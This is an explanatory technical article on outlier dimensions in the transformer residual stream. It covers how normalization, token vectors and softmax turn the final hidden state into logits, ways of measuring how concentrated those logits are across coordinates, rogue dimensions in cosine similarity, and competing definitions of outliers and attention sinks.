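# Outlier dimensions in the transformer residual stream and their effect on output logits

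## How the final hidden state becomes logits

A transformer is the type of neural network behind today's large language models and many image classifiers. For each piece of its input, it keeps a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that every layer revises. In most trained transformers, a few entries of the vector are far larger than the rest on nearly every input. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, cite values up to 20 times larger than any other. Researchers call these entries outlier dimensions, and their effect on a model's predictions is not fully understood. One proposal is that they act as gates, with their values controlling how much the rest of the vector counts. Any test of this idea has to account for the network's last few operations, which turn the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each possible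 output.

### From text to the final hidden state

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Each vocabulary item has a learned vector called an embedding. For each token position, the model keeps a vector that starts as the token's embedding, and every layer adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Its numbered entries are its coordinates, or dimensions. A direction is more general, since it can mix many coordinates in fixed proportions.

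The layers come in pairs, an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. The attention layer moves information between positions, so the vector at the word "it" can receive information from the noun several words back. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately. Both take the current residual stream as input and add their result to it. A later layer can therefore remove what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this.

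The final hidden state is the vector after the last layer. It is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the layers. Llama-3-8B has 32 pairs of layers, so it adds 64 layer outputs to the embedding. A GPT-style model predicts the next token from the final hidden state at the last position of the text.

### The final normalization

Scoring does not start from the final hidden state as it stands. In the design that *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) describes as common in large language models, each layer normalizes its own copy of the residual stream before working on it, and one more normalization follows the last layer. The older of the two usual recipes is LayerNorm, which Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016), in *Layer Normalization*, proposed as a way to stabilize and speed up training. Write $x$ for the final hidden state before normalization, $d$ for its number of coordinates and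 $h$ for the result. Then

$$h_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + b_i, \qquad \mu=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j, \qquad \sigma=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}(x_j-\mu)^2}.$$

The layer subtracts the mean $\mu$ of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma$, multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain $g_i$ and adds a learned bias $b_i$. It computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ separately for each vector but uses the same gains and biases for every input.

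Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, suspected that subtracting the mean did little of the useful work, and left it out. Their RMSNorm is

$$h_i = g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2}.$$

RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm in the original paper's experiments and cut running time by 7% to 64%, depending on the model. Implementations add a tiny constant under the square root to avoid division by zero, as in the formula in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026).

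The length of the final hidden state before normalization has no effect of its own on the logits. If every coordinate of $x$ doubles, the denominator in both normalizations doubles too, so $h$ stays the same apart from the effect of the tiny constant. The proportions among the coordinates do affect the logits, and a single coordinate can matter a great deal because all of them share one denominator. For example, with a gain of about 1.22 on every coordinate, RMSNorm turns both $(4, -2, 2, 0)$ and $(40, -20, 20, 0)$ into $(2, -1, 1, 0)$. If only the first coordinate rises from 4 to 40, the input is $(40, -2, 2, 0)$ and the output is about $(2.44, -0.12, 0.12, 0)$. The first output coordinate grows by less than a quarter, and the other nonzero ones shrink to about an eighth of their previous size.

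Dividing by the root mean square makes the squares of the coordinates add up to $d$, so before the gain is applied, no coordinate can exceed $\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 64 for a vector of 4,096 entries. A coordinate reaches that limit only if all the others are zero.

### Scoring against the token vectors

The unembedding matrix has one row per vocabulary item. Each row is a token vector, as long as the hidden state, and the logit of token $t$ is the dot product of its vector $u_t$ with the normalized hidden state, plus a bias $c_t$ in the models that have one:

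$$z_t = u_t\cdot h + c_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_{ti}\,h_i + c_t .$$

Coordinate $i$ contributes $u_{ti}h_i$ to the logit of token $t$. Some papers, such as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023), store the token vectors as columns of the matrix rather than rows, but the logits are the same.

Suppose a toy model has a four-dimensional hidden state, a vocabulary of three tokens, and no output bias. After normalization and gain, the hidden state is $(2, -1, 1, 0)$.

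| Token vector | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.79 |
| B: (0, −1, 0.5, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.18 |
| C: (0.5, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The four middle columns show each coordinate's contribution to the logits. The second coordinate of the hidden state is negative, but it raises B's logit because the second entry of B's token vector is also negative. The first coordinate is the largest, but it contributes nothing to B's logit. A coordinate's effect on a logit depends on the matching entry in the token vector as well as on the coordinate's size.

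Because the logit is a sum over coordinates, we can divide the coordinates into any groups and add up each group's contribution separately. In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) do this for the outlier dimensions and for all remaining coordinates, then compare the two sums for a given token.

The logits can also be split by layer. Since the final hidden state is a sum of layer outputs, one can multiply each output separately by the unembedding matrix, a procedure known as direct logit attribution. This split is exact only if the normalization denominator is held at the value computed from the full sum. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) justifies the procedure on the ground that the logit is a linear function of the summed layer outputs, but this is not quite right, because the denominator itself depends on that sum.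 Removing one layer's output changes the denominator and therefore every other layer's contribution. Splitting by coordinates after normalization avoids this problem because the division has already been done.

The contributions describe the current score, so researchers change a coordinate to find out what it does. Zero ablation sets the coordinate to 0. In the toy model, doing this to the first coordinate after normalization leaves logits of 1, 1.5 and −1, which puts B ahead of A. Mean ablation replaces the coordinate with its average over many inputs, which removes its variation between inputs but keeps any constant amount it adds to each logit. Making either change before normalization also changes the shared denominator.

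### From logits to probabilities

Logits can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that are positive and sum to 1:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}} .$$

The exponentials of the logits 3, 1.5 and 0 are about 20.1, 4.5 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 25.6, gives the last column of the table.

Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities. If each $z_t$ grows by $k$, every exponential is multiplied by $e^k$, which cancels between numerator and denominator. Only differences between logits matter, so A is $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5, times as probable as B, and would still be at logits of 103 and 101.5. A coordinate can therefore directly favour one token over another only to the extent that their token vectors differ there. If a coordinate has the value 50 and every token vector holds 0.3 in that place, it adds 15 to every logit.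 This would dominate any list of contributions, but it has no direct effect on the prediction.

Multiplying all logits by a positive factor below 1 flattens the probability distribution but keeps the ranking. Halving the toy logits to 1.5, 0.75 and 0 gives probabilities of about 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. A still ranks first, but its probability is much lower. As the factor approaches zero, each of the three probabilities approaches one third. A factor above 1 sharpens the distribution. A test that records only the top-ranked token would miss these changes, but the probability of the correct token, or a loss computed from it, would show them.

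If each logit includes a bias $c_t$, shrinking the coordinates of $h$ can change the ranking of tokens, because the dot products shrink and the biases do not. As $h$ approaches zero, the biases alone determine the prediction.

### Biases and shared matrices in actual models

Model families differ in which of these terms they include. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) describes the prediction heads of GPT-2 and BERT. GPT-2 applies LayerNorm to the hidden state and takes the dot product of the result with each token's vector, with no output bias. BERT first passes the hidden state through an additional dense layer with a nonlinear activation, then applies LayerNorm, takes the dot products and adds an output bias for each token.

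GPT-2 has no separate output bias, but the bias $b$ inside LayerNorm acts as one. It is the same for every input, so it adds a fixed amount $u_t\cdot b$ to the logit of token $t$. RMSNorm, as defined above, has no such term, so in a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, any constant part of the logits has to come from the hidden state.

In GPT-2, each coordinate after normalization is still the same coordinate of the residual stream, shifted and rescaled, so its contribution to a logit can be read from a single product. BERT's dense layer also mixes all the coordinates before they are multiplied by the token vectors, so a single product no longer gives the contribution of one residual stream coordinate.

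Model families also differ in whether they use one matrix or two for embedding and unembedding. Models with tied embeddings use one matrix, so each token has the same vector at input and output. Tying goes back to 2017 work on recurrent networks, where it improved predictions and reduced the number of parameters. GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and Gemma adopted it, according to *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026), while Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 keep separate matrices at sizes of several billion parameters. The choice depends largely on model size, and *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) lists Llama-3.2 and SmolLM2 among the small and medium models that still tie. Tying can save many parameters even in a bigger model, since a second matrix would add about 918 million to Gemma-2-9B.

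In a tied model, each entry of a token's vector sets the starting value of a coordinate when the token is an input, and weights the final value of the same coordinate when the model scores the token as an output. The output role seems to shape these entries more. *Kronecker Embeddings* cites a finding by Lopardo and colleagues (2026) that tied matrices resemble the unembedding matrices of comparable untied models more than those models' input embeddings, apparently because the output side dominates the training signal early on.

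Macocco and colleagues study eight language models that cover most of these combinations. For all eight, they write the logit as just a dot product, with no output bias.

| Model | Coordinates | Vocabulary | Normalization | Normalization bias | Tied embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 4,096 | 128,256 | RMSNorm | no | no |
| Mistral-7B | 4,096 | 32,768 | RMSNorm | no | no |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3,584 | 256,128 | RMSNorm | no | yes |
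| OLMo-2-13B | 5,120 | 100,352 | RMSNorm | no | no |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5,120 | 152,064 | RMSNorm | no | no |
| Pythia-12B | 5,120 | 50,688 | LayerNorm | yes | no |
| OPT-13B | 5,120 | 50,272 | LayerNorm | yes | yes |
| Stable LM 2 12B | 5,120 | 100,352 | LayerNorm | yes | no |

### Class vectors

A classifier computes logits the same way, but uses a short list of classes instead of the vocabulary and class vectors instead of token vectors. To classify a text with BERT, *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?* (2019) takes the final hidden state (768 numbers in BERT-base) of a special token placed at the start of the text and computes its dot product with each class's learned vector. BERT applies LayerNorm at the end of each layer, so the state has already been through a LayerNorm before the dot product. With two classes, such as positive and negative reviews, only the difference between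 the two logits affects the prediction, so the classifier can be reduced to a single vector, the difference between the two class vectors.

Some models put another layer between the final hidden state and the logits. In *Improving BERT Fine-tuning with Embedding Normalization* (2019), the hidden state passes through a dense layer and a tanh function, which confines every value to the range from −1 to 1, before the model applies the class vectors and class biases. An extreme value in the residual stream can still push many of these outputs towards their limits, but it cannot reach a class vector at its original size.

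The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer et al., 2020) cuts an image into small square patches, treats each patch as a token and adds one extra token for classification. The final hidden state of the extra token goes through LayerNorm. During fine-tuning on a new set of images, a single linear layer with one class vector per class then produces the logits. This layer starts at zero, so every class has the same logit at first, and all later values in the class vectors come from fine-tuning.

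CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, departs furthest from the pattern. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and no fixed list of classes. The user writes a short description of each class, and the text encoder turns it into the class vector. As *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) describes, CLIP scales the image vector and the class vector to length 1, takes their dot product, which is the cosine of the angle between them, and multiplies it by a learned scale. There is no bias. The scale starts at about 14, and training caps it at 100. *Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) uses 100 as a constant in its formula for the logit. At that scale, cosines of 0.30 and 0.28 become logits of 30 and 28, which makes the first class about seven times as probable as the second.

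CLIP's learned scale is an explicit version of the multiplying factor described in the softmax section, and it is the same for every image. CLIP also applies a linear projection to each encoder's output before the comparison. The projection mixes the coordinates, as BERT's dense layer does, so a large entry in a vector that CLIP compares need not correspond to a large entry in either encoder's residual stream.

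## Large logits from many aligned coordinates or from a few large ones

There are two ways to write the dot product that gives a token its logit. Leaving out any output bias,

$$z_t = \lVert u_t\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_t = \sum_{i=1}^{d} u_{ti}h_i ,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the token vector $u_t$ and the normalized hidden state $h$. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The first form shows what a large logit needs, namely long vectors or a small angle, but not which coordinates produce it. The second form lists the coordinates. A high cosine can come from thousands of coordinates that agree slightly more often than chance, or from one coordinate that is very large in both vectors.

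### What can still raise a logit after normalization

The residual stream vector tends to get longer as layers add to it. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (Tuomi, 2026) reports that in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter language model, its average length is 25.9 at the input of layer 2 and 131.9 at the input of layer 28. This growth does not directly affect the logits, because the final normalization divides it out.

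The gain complicates the picture a little, since it stretches some coordinates after the division. We can move it into the token vectors. Let $n$ be the normalized state before the gain and let $w_{ti}=g_i u_{ti}$. Each product $w_{ti}n_i$ equals the old $u_{ti}h_i$, so the contributions stay the same, and for RMSNorm the logit becomes

$$z_t = w_t\cdot n = \sqrt{d}\,\lVert w_t\rVert\cos(w_t,n).$$

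Because $\sqrt{d}$ is a constant and $\lVert w_t\rVert$ is the same for every input, only the direction of $n$ can change a token's logit from one input to the next. Between tokens, a longer $w_t$ increases the logit's magnitude, whether the logit is positive or negative. The same holds for LayerNorm, apart from the effect of its bias.

A coordinate can be extreme in the residual stream and still contribute little to the logits if its gain is small, because the logits are computed from the values after the gain is applied. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives an example from a 24.6-billion-parameter model. The team calls the model's coordinate 304 a residual sink, meaning a fixed coordinate that stays large across most tokens. Most of the gains in the normalization layer stay close to 1, but the gain at 304 scales the large value down right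 after the division. If a coordinate is 40 after the division and its gain is 0.05, the value that enters the dot product with each token vector is 2.

### Two ways to reach the same logit

In a model with 4,096 coordinates, $n$ has length 64. If a token's vector $w_t$ has length 1 with the gain included, its logit is 64 times the cosine of the angle between $n$ and $w_t$.

If the token vector points in a random direction relative to $n$, the cosine is typically about ±1/64 and the logit is about ±1. Real token vectors are not quite random. *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025) lists average cosines between input embeddings of 0.12 in T5-large and 0.32 in RoBERTa-large, where random vectors would average zero. The embeddings evidently share a component, which also raises or lowers many logits together in a model with tied embeddings.

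A cosine of 0.3 gives a logit of 19.2. In the most evenly spread case, every coordinate of $n$ is 1 or −1 and every entry of $w_t$ is 1/64 or −1/64. Each coordinate then contributes 1/64 to the logit if the two entries have the same sign and −1/64 if they don't. The logit reaches 19.2 when the signs agree in 65% of the coordinates, which is far above the 50%, give or take 0.8 percentage points, expected by chance.

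A single large coordinate can produce the same logit. If a coordinate of $n$ is 40 and the corresponding entry of $w_t$ is 0.48, their product is 19.2. If the other contributions cancel, this is the whole logit, and the cosine is again 0.3. The value 40 accounts for 39% of the squared length of $n$, which leaves the other 4,095 coordinates with a typical size of 0.78. With an ordinary entry of 1/64 in $w_t$, the large coordinate would contribute only about 0.6, so it has little effect on a token's logit unless that token's vector also has an unusually large entry there.

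| | Spread | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Largest coordinate of $n$ | 1 | 40 |
| Matching entry of $w_t$ | 0.016 | 0.48 |
| Largest contribution | 0.016 | 19.2 |
| Cosine | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Logit | 19.2 | 19.2 |

Nothing in the logit or the cosine separates the two columns. What differs is how concentrated the contributions are. To measure this, write $c_{ti}$ for the contribution of coordinate $i$, rank the coordinates by the absolute size of their contributions, and divide the sum of the top $k$ by the logit:

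$$S_k(t)=\frac{1}{z_t}\sum_{i\in \text{top }k} c_{ti}.$$

In the concentrated case, $S_1$ is 100%, and zeroing the coordinate with the value 40 after normalization would remove the whole logit. In the spread case, no coordinate supplies more than 0.08% of the logit, and zeroing a random 1% of the coordinates would reduce the logit by about 0.2 on average.

The numerator of $S_k$ has to keep the signs of the contributions. In the concentrated case, the 4,095 small contributions cancel out, but their absolute values add up to about 44 if we assume that they are all the same size. If we ignored the signs, the large coordinate would therefore carry only 30% of the total. Keeping the signs has two drawbacks: $S_k$ can exceed 100% when the remaining coordinates lower the token's logit, and it means little when the logit is near zero.

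Picking the largest contributions after computing them also introduces a selection effect, because their share will look high even for random vectors. Macocco and colleagues avoid this by selecting coordinates with large values across many inputs before adding up their contributions to any particular token's logit.

### Contributions relative to the rest of the vocabulary

A raw contribution can be large and still make no difference to the prediction, because any amount that all the logits share cancels in the softmax. The remedy is to subtract the average over the vocabulary. With $\bar w_i$ as the average of entry $i$ over all $V$ token vectors, the centred contribution is

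$$\tilde c_{ti} = (w_{ti}-\bar w_i)\,n_i, \qquad \bar w_i=\frac{1}{V}\sum_{s} w_{si}.$$

The centred contributions add up to $z_t$ minus the average logit, apart from any biases, and they give the same probabilities as before. The toy model from the previous section, with hidden state $(2,-1,1,0)$ and an average token vector of about $(0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.33)$, shows how centring changes the individual contributions.

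| Token | Coord. 1 | Coord. 2 | Coord. 3 | Coord. 4 | Centred logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| B | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |

Before centring, the first coordinate contributed nothing to B's logit. After centring, its contribution to B is negative, because it raises the logits of competing tokens. It added 1 to C's logit, which equals the average, so its centred contribution to C is zero.

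Centring can also show that a logit is less concentrated in one coordinate than it looks. If the average token has an entry of 0.45 at the coordinate with the value 40, the token with the entry 0.48 gains only 40 × 0.03, or 1.2, over the average. The other 18 of its 19.2 logit is a shift that every token receives.

Macocco and colleagues, who report uncentred contributions, find that the outlier dimensions in OLMo-2-13B contribute negatively even to the tokens they favour. These dimensions contribute even more negatively to a comparison group of tokens, so they help the favoured tokens relative to that group. The sign of the uncentred contributions is misleading here, so the concentration measure should use centred contributions in the numerator and the centred logit in the denominator.

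The plain average over the vocabulary is a convention, since subtracting any fixed vector from all the token vectors leaves the probabilities alone. It gives a very rare token the same weight as a serious competitor. For small changes in the hidden state, the more exact reference is an average weighted by the current probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial \log p_t}{\partial n_i}=w_{ti}-\sum_s p_s w_{si}.$$

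To explain why a model preferred one token to one other, it is simpler still to use the difference between their two vectors.

### Rotating the coordinates away

"A few large coordinates" is a statement about the hidden state and also about the axes we use to describe it. Let $Q$ be a rotation of the $d$-dimensional space, and apply it to both the hidden state before normalization and every token vector with its gain folded in. A rotation preserves lengths, so RMSNorm divides by the same number as before and returns $Qn$. It also preserves dot products, so

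$$(Qw_t)\cdot(Qn)=w_t\cdot n .$$

Applying the same rotation to the residual vector and the token vectors leaves every logit unchanged but changes how much each coordinate contributes. Some rotations turn a single axis into a vector whose 4,096 entries are all 1/64 or −1/64. The coordinate with the value 40 then becomes 4,096 entries of size 0.625, and the matching token entry of 0.48 becomes 4,096 entries of size 0.0075. Matching entries have the same sign, so the single contribution of 19.2 becomes 4,096 contributions of about 0.0047, which still add up to 19.2.

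A rotation can also concentrate an evenly spread logit in one coordinate. If we rotate so that the first axis lies along $n$, the hidden state becomes $(64, 0, 0, \dots)$, and the first entry of the rotated token vector is the cosine, 0.3. The logit is now a single product, 64 × 0.3, so $S_1$ is 100%.

*A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets out the exact conditions for this argument. If gains remain between the normalization and the weights that follow it, the equality fails unless all the gains are the same, because scaling coordinates by different amounts and then rotating gives a different result from rotating first. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal, so a rotation must keep that direction fixed or reverse it. SliceGPT, a model compression method, avoids this restriction by moving the mean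 subtraction into the weights that write to the residual stream and then using RMSNorm.

To preserve the logits alone, it is enough to apply the same rotation to the last hidden state and the token vectors. *ARO* (2026) explains that rotating an entire network requires the embeddings, all the layers and the output matrix to share one rotation. *QuaRot* (2024) and *DFRot* (2024) rotate language models to remove outliers before quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits and is less accurate when some values are extreme. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model gives the same output as the original for every input.

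A model can compute the same function without an extreme coordinate, because a direction in the rotated model has the same effect on the logits as the outlier dimension in the original. This does not invalidate ablations, since zeroing a coordinate in the original model has the same effect on the output as removing the component along the matching direction in the rotated one. The original axes are not arbitrary either, because training favours particular coordinates. But finding that one coordinate contributes most of a logit shows both that the states and the token vectors share a strong direction and that this direction lies close to an axis.

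Measures based on principal components can check for the shared direction without reference to the axes. Principal components are the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, and they turn with the vectors under a rotation. Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, use the participation ratio

$$PR=\frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\left(\sum_j\lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

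where $\lambda_j$ is the variance along component $j$ and $K$ is the number of components. It is 1 when the variance is even and $1/K$ when a single direction holds all of it. It describes variation across many inputs, however, so it cannot replace $S_k$ for a single logit.

How concentrated the variance is also depends heavily on the layer. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, found that very few components account for over 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia. This coincides with outlier dimensions, whose values reach about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. The variance spreads out again in the final layers, so extreme concentration in the middle layers is weak evidence that the vector the unembedding matrix receives is also concentrated.

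### Rogue dimensions in cosine similarity

The cosine between two hidden states can be written as a sum of contributions from each coordinate, as a logit can, with the second hidden state in place of the token vector. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) used this in *All Bark and No Bite* to explain why the hidden states of randomly chosen words looked so similar. They sampled 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia text and computed each coordinate's average contribution to the cosine in four models with 768 coordinates. One to three coordinates, which they called rogue dimensions, usually contributed most of the cosine. No single coordinate contributed that much in the older word vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe.

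| Model and layer | Average cosine | Share of top 1 | Share of top 3 | $r^2$ without top 1 | $r^2$ without top 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 97% | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 89% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 95% | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.98 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 0.12 | 0.15 |

A single shared coordinate can produce such figures. If two otherwise unrelated states of length 64 both have the value 40 at the same coordinate, their cosine is about 0.39, and if the shared value is 60, it is about 0.88. *Activation Quantization of Vision Encoders Needs Prefixing Registers* (2025) proves the limiting case, in which two vectors converge in direction as their shared coordinate grows.

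A high average cosine can be harmless, because a coordinate with the same large value for every token would raise all the cosines and leave the order of the pairs intact. To test for this, the last two columns of the table give the proportion of the variance in the full cosine that the cosine without the top coordinates explains. In BERT, removing one coordinate leaves almost nothing of the original ordering. In GPT-2, the top coordinate acts more like a constant, and the ordering breaks down only when the top three are removed.

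Timkey and van Schijndel then standardized the states by subtracting each coordinate's mean over a corpus and dividing by its standard deviation, which puts all coordinates on the same scale. This brought cosines between words closer to human judgments of similarity in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. The last layers now matched human judgments about as well as the middle layers did, although they had seemed to lose information about word meaning before standardizing. Subtracting the mean alone was not enough in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the rogue dimensions also vary a great deal.

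The most direct check on newer models is a single-author preprint, *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), which compares nineteen text encoders by the share of total variance in their most variable coordinate. That share is 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3.2% in Mistral-7B, whereas an even split over 4,096 coordinates would give 0.02%. It is at most 0.5% in most models trained specifically to compare texts by cosine. In the nine encoders with a share above 1%, removing the top ten principal directions raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the reference labels from 0.32 to 0.42. Removing these directions also eliminated 87% of the best alternative similarity measure's advantage over cosine, compared with 10% for ten random directions.

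This supports the older result for some current models, though in a weaker form. A coordinate that is large but constant can add to the cosine but has no variance, so a share of variance is different from a share of the cosine. Parupudi also removes principal directions and does not try standardizing. The highest figure in the set, 41% for GPT-2, comes from averaging the states of all tokens in a sentence, and one early token with enormous values can dominate such an average. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), this produced cosines near 1 for almost any pair of words. The Qwen2.5 and Mistral figures use only the last token, which avoids this problem. The baseline similarity between states for different prompts also varies by model. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports average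 cosines of around 0.2 for Llama and Mistral, and around 0.8 for Pythia.

A dimension can dominate the cosine between hidden states without dominating the logits. When Timkey and van Schijndel zeroed one coordinate at a time in the last four layers, the rogue dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet had very little influence on the predicted probabilities. The mismatch was milder in BERT. One possible reason is that the token vectors barely differ at those coordinates, so the centred contributions are small even when the values are large. The ablation method also matters, because setting a coordinate's gain and bias in LayerNorm to zero leaves the shared denominator unchanged. If a rogue dimension affects the output mainly by enlarging that denominator, their test would not detect it.

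Single coordinates are harder to dismiss in newer models. *Embracing Anisotropy* (2026) zeroed each coordinate in turn in Gemma-2-2b-it and Qwen3-8B and found a few whose removal sharply cut accuracy on test questions. However, each coordinate was zeroed at every layer, so the damage may have occurred well before the final hidden state was multiplied by the token vectors.

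## What counts as an outlier dimension and why it sits on one coordinate

Researchers use the word "outlier" for at least three things in transformers. An outlier dimension is a coordinate of the residual stream that is large on most inputs. A massive activation is an enormous value that appears in a few coordinates only at particular tokens, often the first token of the text. "Outlier" can also mean an unusually large learned weight. All three can occur in the same model, sometimes at the same coordinate, but they affect the logits by different routes, so a finding about massive activations may not hold for outlier dimensions.

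### Definitions and thresholds

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, found the outliers in the parameters of BERT and similar models. A few LayerNorm gains and biases have very high magnitude, at the same coordinates in layer after layer, and disabling them does great damage. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022) replicated this in *Outlier dimensions that disrupt transformers are driven by frequency*. When they disabled 48 of BERT-base's 110 million parameters, its performance on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, dropped by nearly 30%. One gain and one bias per layer at just two coordinates add up to 48 parameters across BERT-base's 12 layers.

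In *LLM.int8()*, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied activations, the values a model computes for a particular input, because extreme activations made it hard to quantize large models to 8 bits. They define an outlier coordinate as one that reaches a magnitude of at least 6 in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. Because the cutoff of 6 is absolute, the result depends on where in the model the values are measured, and a coordinate can pass the test before a normalization but fail it afterwards.

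*Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen, et al., 2024) defines massive activations as single values, not whole coordinates. A massive activation has a magnitude above 100 and is roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. If the other values in a vector of 4,096 entries follow a bell curve, one massive activation accounts for about 99% of the vector's squared length. Before applying the gain, RMSNorm would scale that activation to nearly 64 and shrink the others to about 0.1.

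*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the factor of 1,000 but measures against the mean, and applies it to activations, weights and attention. For attention, it adds up what each token receives from all positions. The attention weights from each position sum to 1, so the average token receives a total of 1. In the paper's sequences of 2,048 tokens, an attention outlier therefore receives more than 1,000 out of a total of 2,048, or about half of all attention.

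An and colleagues found that the three types occur together in Llama-2-7B. The large weights are in the output matrices of the second and the last two feed-forward layers. Each row of these matrices writes to one coordinate of the residual stream, and in every case the rows with large weights matched the coordinates with extreme activations, such as 1415 and 2533. About 95% of the token positions with extreme activations were also attention outliers.

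Large weights are not universal, though. *Basic Facts about Language Model Internals* describes the weight matrices of GPT-2 as nearly Gaussian and, unlike the activations, mostly free of outliers. Both accounts may be right, since they concern different models and a handful of extreme entries is hard to see in a histogram of millions of weights. The histogram also leaves out the LayerNorm gains and biases, where Kovaleva and colleagues found their outliers.

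Macocco and colleagues returned to whole coordinates. They took 50,000 passages from Wikipedia, gave each model the first 100 words of each passage and recorded the hidden state at the last position. Write $h_j^{(n)}$ for coordinate $j$ on passage $n$, and let $q$ be the value that only 1% of all magnitudes in the layer exceed, counting every coordinate on every passage. Coordinate $j$ is an outlier dimension if

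$$\left|\,\underset{n}{\mathrm{median}}\; h_j^{(n)}\right| > q .$$

Such a coordinate is in the top 1% on at least half of the passages, so at most 2% of a layer's coordinates can qualify, or 102 out of 5,120. The counts in the last layer range from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen2.5-14B.

Every layer has a top 1%, so the criterion does not guarantee that the coordinates it selects are extreme in absolute terms. Macocco and colleagues checked this separately and found that the selected coordinates were on average at least 8.8 standard deviations above the mean magnitude in each of the eight models, and 29 in OPT-13B. The sample contains only the last position of each passage, so massive activations at the first token cannot affect the count.

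*A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, from the Qwen team, ranks the coordinates by their average magnitude over all tokens, layers and inputs, without a cutoff, and plots them in that order. A residual sink appears as a vertical stripe across the tokens. The plot is necessary because a coordinate can have a high average without being large at most tokens. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a value of 1,000 at the first token adds 1 to a coordinate's average even if the coordinate is close to zero everywhere else.

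| Work | What it examines | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Kovaleva and colleagues | LayerNorm gains and biases | Very large at the same coordinate across layers |
| Dettmers and colleagues | Coordinates | Magnitude of 6 or more, in 25% of layers and 6% of positions |
| Sun and colleagues | Single values | Above 100 and about 1,000 times the median |
| An and colleagues | Activations, weights, attention | More than 1,000 times the mean |
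| Macocco and colleagues | Coordinates in one layer | Median in the top 1% of the layer's values |
| The Qwen team | Coordinates across all layers | Rank by average magnitude, no cutoff |

The criteria select very different numbers of outliers. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layers of their eight models when they used An and colleagues' test, but every one of these layers had outlier dimensions by their own definition.

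### Four models with different kinds of attention

The Qwen team compared four large language models on the same texts. Qwen3-Next has a gate in its attention layers, GPT-OSS has learnable attention sinks, and Qwen3-235B-A22B and DeepSeek-V3 have neither.

These changes matter because softmax turns an attention head's scores for the tokens it can see into weights that add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still place its weight somewhere. Models commonly learn to place it on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. That token's value vector (the content that attention would copy from it) is small, so the head adds little. A massive activation helps to create a sink because, after normalization, almost the whole vector lies in one or two coordinates, and the features a head uses to recognize the token are therefore nearly the same whatever the text.

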